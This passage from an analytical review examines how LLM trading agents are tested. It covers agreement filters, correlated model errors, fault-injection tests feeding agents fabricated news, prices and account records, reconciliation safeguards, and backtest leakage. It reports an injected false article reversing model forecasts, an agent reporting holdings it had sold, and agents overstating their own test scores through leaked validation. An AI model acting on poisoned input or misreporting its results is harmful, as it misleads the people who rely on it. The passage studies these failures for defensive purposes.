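In TrustTrade, several models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4, each write a report on every kind of information. A scorer splits the reports into single claims and compares them. For claims that contain numbers, the similarity of two claims is

*s* = λ · cos(*e*, *e*′) + (1 − λ) · exp(−|*x* − *x*′| / σ).

Here *e* and *e*′ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each claim, and their cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. The figures in the claims are *x* and *x*′. The second term is 1 when the figures are equal and shrinks as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by σ. The weight λ sets how much meaning counts relative to the figures.

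The scorer links two claims from different reports when *s* reaches a threshold τ. Claims that are linked, directly or through other claims, form a group, and each group receives the score

*S* = α · (share of all reports with a claim in the group) + (1 − α) · (average similarity within the group).

Suppose three reports give a company's revenue growth as 12% (A), 13% (B) and 4% (C). Their wording is otherwise almost the same, so the similarity in meaning is 0.95 for every pair. Let λ and α be 0.5, σ be 4 percentage points and τ be 0.7.

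| Reports | Meaning | Numbers | *s* | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.54 | No |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.53 | No |

A and B form a group with a score of 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.86, or about 0.77. C is alone in its group, so the formula for average similarity divides by zero. If a developer sets that average to 0, C scores 0.17 and gets little weight. If the developer sets it to 1, C scores 0.67, close to the score for A and B.

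The choice of λ matters even more. At λ = 0.8, the similarity of A and C rises to 0.79, because the sentences differ in only one number. All three claims then fall into one group with a score of 0.91. The system would report stronger agreement than before, although C still contradicts the other two.

Two other parts make the agent's decisions more consistent. A program that doesn't use a language model calculates returns, volatility and trends over periods from 1 to 360 days, then uses fixed rules to turn them into a forecast. For example, a price above its 5-, 10- and 20-day averages adds two points to the case for a rise. The same prices always give the same forecast, so the trader has at least one input that doesn't change from run to run.

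The other part is a memory of past trades. The program records each trade and fills in its return only after enough days have passed. One language-model agent then reviews results over 1 to 14 days, and another reviews results over 28 to 360 days. Their comments go into the next prompt so the trader can take less risk when results get worse.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

In the first quarter of 2024, keeping only high-agreement information raised the average return from roughly 10% to about 26%, and the maximum drawdown from about 3% to 8%. The price indicators raised the return by about one percentage point and slightly reduced the drawdown. The memory reduced the drawdown further but slightly lowered the return.

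Return and drawdown both grew by a factor of about 2.6, as one would expect if the agent had simply held more stock in a rising market. Nvidia's shares gained about 80% that quarter and Alphabet's about 8%, while Apple's lost about 11%. Buying equal amounts of all three and holding them would also have returned about 26%, though with larger falls along the way. The filter may have improved the agent's choices, but we can't tell from the return.

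Leakage is also a problem for this period, since Grok-4 came out in July 2025 and its training text probably covers early 2024. Filtering by agreement offers little protection, because models that have memorized the same price rise will agree about it.

Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test from 1 January to 18 February 2026, in which the agents decided at 1 p.m. each trading day using only information available by then. Most of the fixed trading rules in the comparison lost money. Among the single models, GPT-4o-mini did well on Apple, Grok-4 on Alphabet and GPT-5-mini on Nvidia. Averaged over the three stocks, TrustTrade had higher returns and lower risk than the other methods.

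This result does not depend on remembered prices, but it covers only 32 trading days. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√*T*, where *T* is the length of the test in years. For 32 days it is about 2.8, so the 95% interval is about 11 units wide, nearly three times as wide as in Wang's tests of about a year. Luck could produce almost any ranking of the methods. The test was also too short for the long-term memory to have much effect. If the memory was empty at the start, the agent could have known some 28-day results by the end, but none for 90 days or more.

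### When agreement is evidence

In the example with three reports, suppose that A and B both took their figure from the same false article, while C took its figure from the company's filing. The similarities stay the same, and the formula doesn't account for where each report got its information, so the scorer still rates A and B above C. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can suppress correct evidence when only a minority of sources report it.

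Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so their agreement is strong evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 2.9%. If the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, the figure is 5%, and the weaker model adds no protection beyond the better one.

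Using models from different developers, as TrustTrade does, should lower the correlation. Among 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But shared errors hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgements and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Using more accurate models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree more often when they are wrong.

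Trading signals can be even more alike. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) separately asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. All three made a call on the same stock and day in 189 cases. Of these cases, all three recommended buying in about 97% of those in calm markets and about 96% of those after the market had fallen. Models that make the same call are right or wrong together, so the correlation of their errors was 0.96.

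The three models provide 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent opinions, which here is 1.03. A majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone. The record leaves out every case where a model recommended holding, which probably makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Even so, a TrustTrade-style filter would have given nearly all of these calls its highest support.

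False news can produce the same unanimity. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, put a false article into the prompts of five recent models from five companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model reversed most of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. Asking the models to spot the false article was not practical, because they also flagged nearly half of the genuine news. Systems that combine eight to ten forecasts were no safer, because their wider searches found the false article more often. Similarly, the median failed in Lu and Zhang's test once most of the articles were false.

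Disagreement is also an unreliable signal. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from seven providers gave to the same earnings calls. Calls that the models disagreed on were not followed by more disagreement among analysts or heavier trading. Much of the disagreement apparently came from the models themselves, so a claim that TrustTrade discards for lack of agreement may be clear in the original document.

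Giving each model different evidence can make their agreement more informative. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which this avoided herding and led agents to revise their forecasts more substantially than when they all shared the same material. In a trading agent, one model could read only company filings, another only prices and a third only news. If all three then agreed, a single false article could not be the reason unless it had already moved the price.

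## Wrong prices and wrong account records: the TradeTrap tests

Agreement between several models does not protect against an error when they all receive the same wrong price. The agents in Alpha Arena misread accurate prices, but an agent with a faulty feed can trade badly even if it reads everything correctly.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) studied wrong prices and account records with fault injection, which means deliberately breaking one part of a system to see how the rest behaves. Each test run had one fault and otherwise matched a run on correct data, so any difference between the two should come from the fault. The agents traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in a replay of October 2025, with $5,000 each and no trading costs. The paper does not name the language model behind them.

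The researchers compared two kinds of agent. An adaptive agent chooses its own steps, so it might look up a price, search the news and check a second price before it orders. A fixed-sequence agent always analyzes first, then decides, then orders.

| What the agent received | Return, adaptive agent | Return, fixed-sequence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 7.81% | 0.91% to 0.99% |
| Correct data and true news | 11.59% | – |
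| False news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| False trades in its records | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False number of shares held | 9.83% | −61.02% |

On correct data, the adaptive agent kept about 75% of its money invested, while the fixed-sequence agent kept less than 25% invested. Because the market rose that month, this difference probably explains much of the gap between their results.

### True and false news

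In the news test, the researchers left all prices unchanged and replaced articles and social-media posts about selected companies with invented crises and breakthroughs.

True news raised the adaptive agent's return but also made it take much larger risks. Its largest position grew from 39% of the account to 80%, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 5.72 to 4.34. With false news, its largest position was 77% and its Sharpe ratio was 3.20.

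These differences are uncertain because the paper gives only one result per condition. In Wang's much longer runs, the random seed alone made a difference of 5.2 percentage points on average, so the 2.6-point gap between false news and no news could easily be chance. The 6.3-point gap between true and false news is better evidence, but it is also a single comparison.

The result for the fixed-sequence agent is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83% return with false news as close to the clean baseline, but in their other tables they report a return near 1% for that agent on correct data. They may have meant the adaptive agent's baseline of 7.81%. Compared with its own baseline, the fixed-sequence agent's return was about six times as high with false news, which is more likely to reflect luck or a difference in set-up than any benefit from the news. The position sizes are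 better evidence that the fixed sequence limited the damage, since the agent's largest position was 19% of the account with or without false news.

### A false crash in Microsoft's price

In another test, the adaptive agent received correct data until 22 October, when its price data began to show a crash and then a recovery that never happened. The social-media posts it received matched the false prices.

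| Date | Microsoft, as shown | Apple, as shown | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | $200.00 (down 61%) | $100.00 (down 60%) | Bought 5 Microsoft and 9 Apple shares |
| 23 October | $520.54 (up 160%) | $258.45 (up 158%) | Sold all its shares |
| 24 October | Stable | Stable | Made no trades and reported that it still held 9 Apple shares |

On the first day, the agent treated the crash as a chance to buy cheaply. It spent $1,900 and had $739 left. Yan and colleagues report that it spent 78% of its cash, but these amounts give 72%. It also planned to buy 31 Nvidia shares, which it could not afford even at the $50 a share that its log implies. Buying would be defensible if the prices were real, but the published log shows no attempt to find out why several of the world's largest companies had apparently lost more than half their value in a day.

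On the second day the agent sold everything to lock in a profit of about $3,030, which existed only in the false data. The log records purchases at $200 and $100, but nobody in the real market was selling at those prices. Five Microsoft shares at about $513 each would have cost roughly $2,565, and the remaining $75 would not have bought one Apple share. Yan and colleagues chart the gap between the account value the agent saw and the value at market prices, but they do not report a return for this test.

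On the third day the agent reported that it had sold only the Microsoft shares and still held Apple shares worth $2,336. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination, but the agent may have received a wrong record rather than forgotten a trade. The published description of that day's input mentions a portfolio check indicating that the agent had kept some of its holdings. The cash the agent reported, $3,352.95, is also within about $11 of what it would have had after selling only Microsoft. Either way, it based its next decision on nine Apple shares it no longer owned, and selling them would have left it with a short position.

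### False account records

Two further tests changed the account records. In the first, the researchers added invented trades, with realistic times and prices, to the file from which the agent reads its positions. These trades appeared to sell existing holdings and buy other stocks. The adaptive agent's return fell by 5.9 percentage points and the fixed-sequence agent's by 1.2 points. Neither agent took extreme positions, and the losses built up slowly, so an owner who watched only the account balance would probably have blamed the market.

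In the second test, the agent received false share counts for selected stocks, while orders filled normally and a separate log kept the true positions. The adaptive agent always saw zero shares of one stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest position reached 63% of the account, up from 39%, and its volatility rose from 13.7% to 20.1%. Because the market rose that month, the agent earned 9.83%, more than with correct records, so judging it by return would have made the fault look like an improvement.

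The fixed-sequence agent had the opposite error. Its record always showed the same positive holding, so it kept selling. Suppose an agent owns 10 shares and wants to own 5, but its record always shows 10. It sells 5 in every round. After two rounds it owns nothing, and after twelve it is short 50 shares, so each $1 rise in the price costs it $50. Each sale also adds cash to the account, so the cash balance looks healthier as the danger grows. In the test, the agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account. The account fell by up to 92% from its peak and ended with a loss of 61%.

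Yan and colleagues conclude that fixed-sequence agents are highly vulnerable to wrong account records, while adaptive agents suffer more from false news and prices. The 61% loss is weak support for this, because the two agents received opposite errors. The adaptive agent's record always showed zero shares, which leads an agent to buy until its cash runs out. The fixed-sequence agent's record always showed that it held shares, which leads an agent to keep selling, and nothing in the simulation stopped those sales. An adaptive agent with the same false holding might also have ended up with a huge short position. When both agents had false trades in their records, the adaptive one lost more.

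The lack of trading costs also makes some of the damage look smaller. When a test reversed the buying and selling cues in the adaptive agent's instructions, the agent made 391 trades instead of 47, and its return fell to 0.89% even though the trades were free.

### Ordinary faults in a running agent

The researchers created these faults on purpose, but similar ones arise by accident. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on live prices with simulated money. It uses Claude models, and fixed code checks its trading rules during market hours.

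In one incident, the broker's system returned a success message with no order number, and the program recorded the order as submitted. This happened with five rules that could each fire only once, so the agent used them up on trades that never existed. No automatic check detected the problem, and the operator found it by reading the journal. In another incident, the program displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

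A code check did catch a third fault, a previous closing price that was not a valid number. In most programming languages, testing whether such a value is above or below another returns "false". A rule to sell if the price is below $170 would therefore never trigger a sale, and the program would give no error message. AllPath has one operator, who is also an author of the paper, so its 20 recorded incidents and defects are not evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

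### Checks on incoming prices

Firms that trade with conventional algorithms already check their data before acting on it. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, recommends checking how recently each piece of market data was updated and comparing it with the previous price, the gap between buying and selling prices, and an average price. If something looks wrong, the system should alert a person and block orders during the investigation.

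The test against the previous price is a plausibility band. One simple version rejects a new price *p* when

|*p* / *p*₀ − 1| > *k* · σ · √*d*.

Here *p*₀ is the last accepted price, σ is the stock's daily volatility, *d* is the number of trading days between the two prices, and *k* sets the width of the band. With a volatility of 1.5% and *k* = 5, the band after one day is 7.5% on either side, which from $513 allows prices between about $475 and $551. The false Microsoft price was a 61% fall, which is 61/1.5, or about 40 standard deviations, so it would have fallen far outside the band.

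The next day's price of $520.54 would have passed, because it was about one standard deviation above $513. Without the band, the system would have stored $200 as the previous price, and the correct price would then have looked like a rise of more than 100 standard deviations.

A band does not catch errors of ordinary size. A false move of 3% is two standard deviations, and real moves of that size happen regularly. A feed that drifts 1% further from the true price every day passes every daily check, yet is about 20% wrong after a month of trading. A frozen feed also passes, since an unchanged price is always inside the band. Catching a frozen feed requires a freshness check, which rejects data older than a set limit.

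The freshness check has to use the date when the figure was observed, because a new message can contain old data. For example, the US inflation report for November 2025 included some rent data from April.

Sometimes a band rejects a true price. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a move of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million trading days, but real shares make such moves far more often, especially after company results. Meta's shares fell 26% on 3 February 2022, well outside the band in the example. Share splits cause the same problem. Nvidia's ten-for-one split in June 2024 cut its share price by about 90% without any loss to shareholders. A program that accepts the new price but keeps the old number of shares will record a 90% loss.

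An agent that stops after a false alarm may also be unable to sell in a real crash. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how often a safety rule raised false alarms in a simulated market. The rule froze new orders for ten minutes when the price fell by more than three standard deviations within a minute. With 400 agents that behaved like a small DeepSeek model, it fired an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut this to 0.2. With agents based on a Gemini model, which traded more, the rule fired 2.4 times per calm hour at the lower threshold and 1.5 times at the higher one.

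An independent second source can settle whether a surprising price is real. A quote from the broker would have exposed the false Microsoft price. The social media posts would not have helped, because the researchers had written them to match it.

Automatic loss limits need the same protection. A stop-loss that reads a false price of $200 would sell real shares, so Wang and Saxena recommend basing these limits on broker or exchange data. Their simulation suggests that a limit should stop the agent from trading rather than sell its shares. When hundreds of agents sold automatically after a 3% loss, each wave of sales pushed the price down to the next agents' limits, and in 400 of 450 shocks the price fell by more than half.

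### Comparing the records with the broker's

Price checks do not reveal a wrong number of shares. For that, the program has to reconcile its account records, which means comparing them with another record of the same trades. *FIDES-Live* (2026), an evaluation of trading agents, gives the calculation. Start with the cash and shares before trading, then apply each filled order:

- new cash = old cash − purchases + sales − fees
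- new shares = old shares + shares bought − shares sold

The result should match the recorded account almost exactly. For example, in the false-price episode, the agent's log showed $739 in cash, 5 Microsoft shares and 9 Apple shares before the sales on 23 October. The agent then sold all the shares and paid no fees.

| | Rebuilt from the sales | Reported on 24 October | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
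| Cash | $739.00 + $2,602.70 + $2,326.05 = $5,667.75 | $3,352.95 | −$2,314.80 |
| Microsoft shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple shares | 0 | 9 | +9 |

A program could have run this comparison before the agent made its next decision, without a language model.

The calculation only shows whether the account agrees with the list of trades. The researchers added invented trades to that list, so an account rebuilt from it would have matched the false records. The program therefore needs a list of trades from an outside source, such as the broker's statement. Many exchanges also send a drop copy, a separate report of a firm's trades in nearly real time, and FIA recommends that firms frequently compare their records with it.

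Article 17 of the EU's technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm requires them to reconcile their trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and data providers. They must do so in real time where those parties supply the information in real time. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, explained that this means comparing the firm's own reports with external ones, so that it finds discrepancies early and knows its true exposure before it breaches a limit. The duty applies to firms, so a private person who builds an agent at home is not required to add the check.

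FIA also recommends a safeguard that does not depend on the account records. The system counts how many times a strategy has traded and re-entered the market without human intervention, and at a set number it switches the strategy off until an authorised person allows it to continue. Such a limit could have stopped both agents that kept trading on a false number of shares. A cap on position size that used the same false number would have failed, because the adaptive agent's record always showed zero shares.

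Researchers have hardly tested these comparisons on language-model agents. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found only two studies that test an agent's records, including *TradeTrap*, and none that injects faults and then reconciles the agent's records with a broker's. They also point out that an agent stores beliefs as well as positions. No broker has a record that could correct a false belief. In their invented example, an agent reads a false headline on the first day, notes that Nvidia's outlook is positive, and buys shares because of that note on the third and fifth days.

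### How 15 published systems rate

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 trading systems from academic papers, including TradingAgents, the framework that TrustTrade builds on. Two experts used fixed criteria to rate each design on four measures of robustness.

| Measure | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs of a crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reacting quickly to a shock | 12 | 3 | 0 |
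| Limiting losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovering after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |

No system earned full credit on any measure, and 39 of the 60 ratings gave no credit. The quick-reaction measure required a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, which matters because TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. On another measure, none of the papers described a system that both records where its news came from and requires a second source before acting.

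A rating of no credit means that the paper does not describe a safeguard, so a running system may still have one. The ratings also depend on judgement, since a parallel assessment by a language model disagreed with the experts on 53% of them. Wang and Saxena therefore checked the published code, which exists for seven of the systems. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's code lacks the risk-control agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. Four of the programs save memories or other text to disk and reuse them without checking the content.

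None of the seven programs sends orders to a broker, so anyone who connects one to a real account has to add the safeguards or rely on the broker's own limits. Switching to a stronger model does not add these safeguards. TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, but its ratings are unchanged because they cover controls outside the model.

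## Trading strategies that fail in a longer or later test: FINSABER

An agent with correct prices and accurate account records can still lose money, because its strategy may never have worked outside the original test. Early papers on trading agents reported large profits from a few months of trading in a few famous stocks. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retested two of these agents over two decades and more than 100 stocks, using a testing program called FINSABER.

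The two agents are FinMem, which gives a language model a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent, which adds software tools and chart reading. Both follow a timing strategy, deciding each day whether to buy, hold or sell one given stock. In the long tests, both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### The published result, run again

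FinMem's published test ran from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. The FINSABER researchers repeated it for four of its stocks. They charged a commission of at least $0.99 per order because the earlier papers did not state their exact costs.

| Return over the six months | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as published | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% |
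| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% |
| Buying and holding the stock | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% |

The published figures beat buy-and-hold on three of the four stocks, the GPT-4o-mini rerun on two, and the GPT-4o rerun only on Tesla. ARIMA, a much older statistical formula that forecasts the next price from recent ones, did better on Microsoft, earning 44.8%.

With the test extended by two months, FinMem's return on Microsoft went from a gain of 23.3% to a loss of 22.0%. The loss comes from another team's run, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

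### Two decades, with failed companies included

Tesla and Netflix are famous partly because their shares rose so much, so a test on them favours any strategy that buys. FINSABER avoids this by choosing stocks only in ways an investor could have at the time. At the start of each year from 2004, it takes the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later left the stock exchange, and picks some by a fixed method. Each strategy then trades each chosen stock separately for a year, and FINSABER averages the results.

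The table gives results for two of the four stock selection methods. One picks five stocks at random (91 different stocks over the whole test), and the other picks the stocks with the largest recent gains (84 stocks).

| Strategy | Random stocks: return a year | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: return a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
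| ATR band (trades when the price leaves its usual range) | 5.1% | 0.23 | 4.3% | 0.20 |
| Trend following | 2.5% | −0.39 | 6.4% | 0.12 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent's 14.0% on recent winners is the best return in the table, yet its Sharpe ratio is close to zero. With the reported volatility of 30.6% and a risk-free rate of 3%, that return would normally give a Sharpe ratio of about 0.36. The gap probably arises because the program averages the ratios of many separate stocks and years. A few very large gains can raise the average return without raising the average ratio much, so most of FinAgent's trades were probably mediocre.

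Neither agent reliably earned more than its exposure to the market would explain. On stocks that had recently done well, FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year, but a result that large could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35), and FinMem's alpha was negative. FinMem also traded far too often and paid five to nine times as much commission as FinAgent, relative to its size.

The simple strategies ran on standard, untuned settings, so a fairer comparison might have made the agents look worse. However, the long test covers only two agents and one small model, so it cannot show how a stronger model would perform.

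### Rising and falling years

Li, Kim and colleagues also sorted the years by the S&P 500's return, counting a gain of 20% or more as a bull year, a loss of 20% or more as a bear year, and anything in between as sideways. In bull years, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In bear years, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97, respectively. The researchers conclude that the agents are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when they fall.

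The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second, which is based on one crisis. Under this rule, 2008 is the only bear year in the test, because the loss in 2022 fell just short of 20%. The sideways group also contains ordinary years in which the index rose by 10% or 15%.

Newer models were cautious in both rising and falling markets. In Wang's test, agents that could not see company names or dates held an average of 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, and no model averaged a return above 8.1%, while the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%. In 2022 they held 44% in stocks, and all six models lost less than the fund on average. They timed the 2020 crash poorly, cutting their share in stocks from 69% at the February peak to 14% when prices hit bottom in late March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had raised it only to 42%. A simple trend-following rule beat every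 model's average in both 2020 and 2026.

### Three reasons why a good backtest decays

A strategy that does well in its first test can do badly in the next for three reasons, and each needs a separate test.

| Reason | What happens | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The model recalls how the test period turned out | Run the same agent before and after its training cutoff, next to a simple rule that has no memory |
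| Selection after the fact | Researchers report the stocks, dates or versions that happened to do best | Keep the agent fixed and run it on all periods, with stocks chosen by the information of the time |
| Market change | A pattern that was real stops paying | Run an unchanged rule, with no memory and no tuning, through several periods |

FINSABER mainly tests selection. GPT-4o-mini's training text runs to October 2023, so the model could have read about nearly every year in both the short and the long test. Leakage was present in both tests, so it cannot easily explain why the results differ. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that FINSABER prevents leakage through the agent's inputs but not through what the model remembers.

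The researchers argue that leakage could only have helped the agents, which would make the evidence that they failed more convincing. This is probably right, but Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a model's general knowledge of a company distracted it more than knowledge of the future helped it.

### Leakage: moving the test past the training cutoff

The best-known test for leakage is in *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which ran five agents, FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents, on Nasdaq-100 stocks. All five used GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, so the model could have seen data from the first test period, April to September 2021, but not from the second, July to December 2024. The researchers picked these half-years because the market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.8% and 13.4%.

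Every agent did much worse in the second period. Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCon), and total returns by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem).

Two further experiments support the idea that the models remembered the past. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 answered 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023. They scored an average of 85% on exact share prices, where full marks required an answer within 1%, and 93% on how prices reacted to events. In the second, the researchers altered or removed the news, prices and indicators that the agents received, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Recall would explain this, but so would a tendency to recommend buying almost every time.

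Li, Zeng and colleagues write that returns collapse to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff, but their figures don't support this. A 72% fall still leaves more than a quarter of the return. In a separate test from July 2024 to June 2025, all three multi-agent systems they tested beat buy-and-hold on all six chosen assets. TradingAgents, for example, earned 59.3% on Nvidia, against 27.8% for buy-and-hold.

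The comparison also cannot fully separate recall from market change, because data from after the cutoff also comes from a later market. Two half-years with the same index return can still differ in which stocks rose and how smoothly. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* illustrates the problem with an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash that traded just before companies announced their earnings. When the agent could see company names, it gained 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 0.26% after it, which looks like clear leakage.

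But a rule of buying before every announcement, which involves no recall, gained about 0.38% on average in 2020 and 2022 and lost 0.33% in 2026, so the market could account for most of the agent's decline. Better evidence of recall is that the agent gained only when it knew the company names. GPT-5.6 Luna, given only the stock's ticker symbol and the dates, also correctly guessed the direction of 59.2% of price reactions before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it.

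Developers often can't run a clean test because they don't know the model's training cutoff. *LiveOption* (2026) evaluated eight models on options trading with data from 2025. Four of the models have no published cutoff, one has a cutoff inside the test period, and one was trained on text from after that period.

### Selection: the best of 50 strategies without skill

Suppose a researcher tests 50 strategies that have no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios still vary by chance. As in the TrustTrade test, the standard error is about 1/√*T* for a test of *T* years, which is 1 for a single year. The largest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean. In a one-year test, the best of the 50 strategies is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, which most investors would consider excellent.

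Each of these strategies has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or roughly 68%.

If the researcher publishes the winner and someone else tests it for another year, its expected ratio is zero. The strategy will seem to have decayed, although neither it nor the market has changed.

The size of the effect depends on how many strategies the researcher tries and, even more, on how long the test lasts.

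| Strategies tried, none with skill | Best Sharpe ratio expected: six-month test | One-year test | 20-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Real strategies often hold the same stocks, so 50 versions of one agent count as fewer than 50 independent attempts. Even so, the early tests were short enough for picking the best attempt to matter a great deal. According to Li, Kim and colleagues, the original papers tested FinMem on five stocks for six months, FinAgent on six stocks for six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks for three months. Nobody outside those teams knows how many prompts, stocks and dates they tried first. Luck could produce FinMem's published Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla after a few dozen attempts.

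### Market change: when a real pattern stops paying

A strategy can also stop working because a real pattern it relied on has disappeared. When investors buy after every fall, a model fitted to recent data will learn to buy when prices fall. If interest rates then rise and prices start to keep falling after a drop, the right response to the same inputs is the opposite trade. This is an example of concept drift.

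Returns can also vary widely from year to year for trading rules that don't use a language model. One of Wang's rules buys a stock when its price rises above its highest level of the last 20 days. It gained 27.6% in 2020, lost 15.1% in 2022, and lost 6.5% in 2026 even though the market rose that year. Leakage and tuning do not explain these differences, because the rule has no training data and its settings never changed. However, the 2020 gain is inflated because the stock list is made up of today's large companies.

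A developer who fitted an agent to 2020 data would have had little warning, because the data that could correct the model did not exist yet. A longer history helps only if it contains a similar market regime. Adding the most recent year and trusting it more than the others can make things worse, as it did in an experiment with recent models.

### Professional data with names and dates hidden

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (November 2026), Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki tested agents in a setting that makes recall very difficult. The agents received futures data of the kind that hedge funds use. Each row described one contract on one day with 178 prepared features, without identifying the contract or the date. The agents wrote and trained their own forecasting models to rank the contracts by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days, and did not trade directly.

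The training data covered about 25 years. A practice year followed, on which agents could check their scores, and then four more rounds of about a year each. The agents never received the outcomes for these later periods. Gaps after the training data and after the practice year kept the 20-day outcomes of each from overlapping with the next period.

In the first experiment, four Claude models received ten different prompts, five times each. The forecasts were useful, with 98% of valid runs having a positive rank correlation with the outcomes in all four rounds. With the three prompts that left the most decisions to the agent, the median correlation ranged from 0.108 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.134 for Fable 5.1. Much of this performance probably came from how people had prepared the features, since a simple equally weighted sum of selected features scored about 0.11.

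In the second experiment, each agent also had to stake a virtual balance of $10 on its forecasts. The payout was the stake multiplied by a score that rewarded accuracy and originality.

| Model | Average return on the virtual balance | Agents that never staked |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark model of the platform | 28.2% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0 of 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 8 of 16 |

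None of the agents beat the benchmark. Opus 5.5 did best when the researchers told it to use the simple weighted sum, which earned 22.7% on average. With a more complex method based on decision trees, it earned 17.6%, and its results varied about four times as much from run to run.

A change of regime misled some agents. Patterns in the practice year were the opposite of those in the 25-year history, and 96% of the valid runs in the first experiment scored negatively on that year. The four rounds that came next followed the long history again. In the second experiment, eight agents had reversed their forecasts to fit the practice year, five of them even though their own tests on the training data contradicted the change. Of the 25 stakes on reversed forecasts, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes.

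Agents also caused leakage themselves. In 28 runs of the first experiment, the agent tested its model on randomly chosen days. Because each outcome covers 20 days, neighbouring days have nearly the same outcome, so the model had in effect already trained on the answers. In 26 of these runs, the agent reported a correlation more than 0.2 above what it later achieved. Agents that tested on a later period reported correlations close to those they later achieved.

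So recent agents can find a real signal in good data without recalling the past, but they did not improve on what the platform's researchers had built. Bencsik and colleagues run that platform and built the benchmark, so they have an interest in the result. The returns are game payouts that leave out trading costs, and all runs share one market history. They also did not check whether a model could identify the time period from the features alone.

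### Gains that survive the controls

Researchers who report gains argue that models fail because they lack guidance. The most careful evidence is *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a live test by two economists at the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator. They had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. A simulated portfolio bought the five highest-scoring stocks and sold short the five lowest-scoring.

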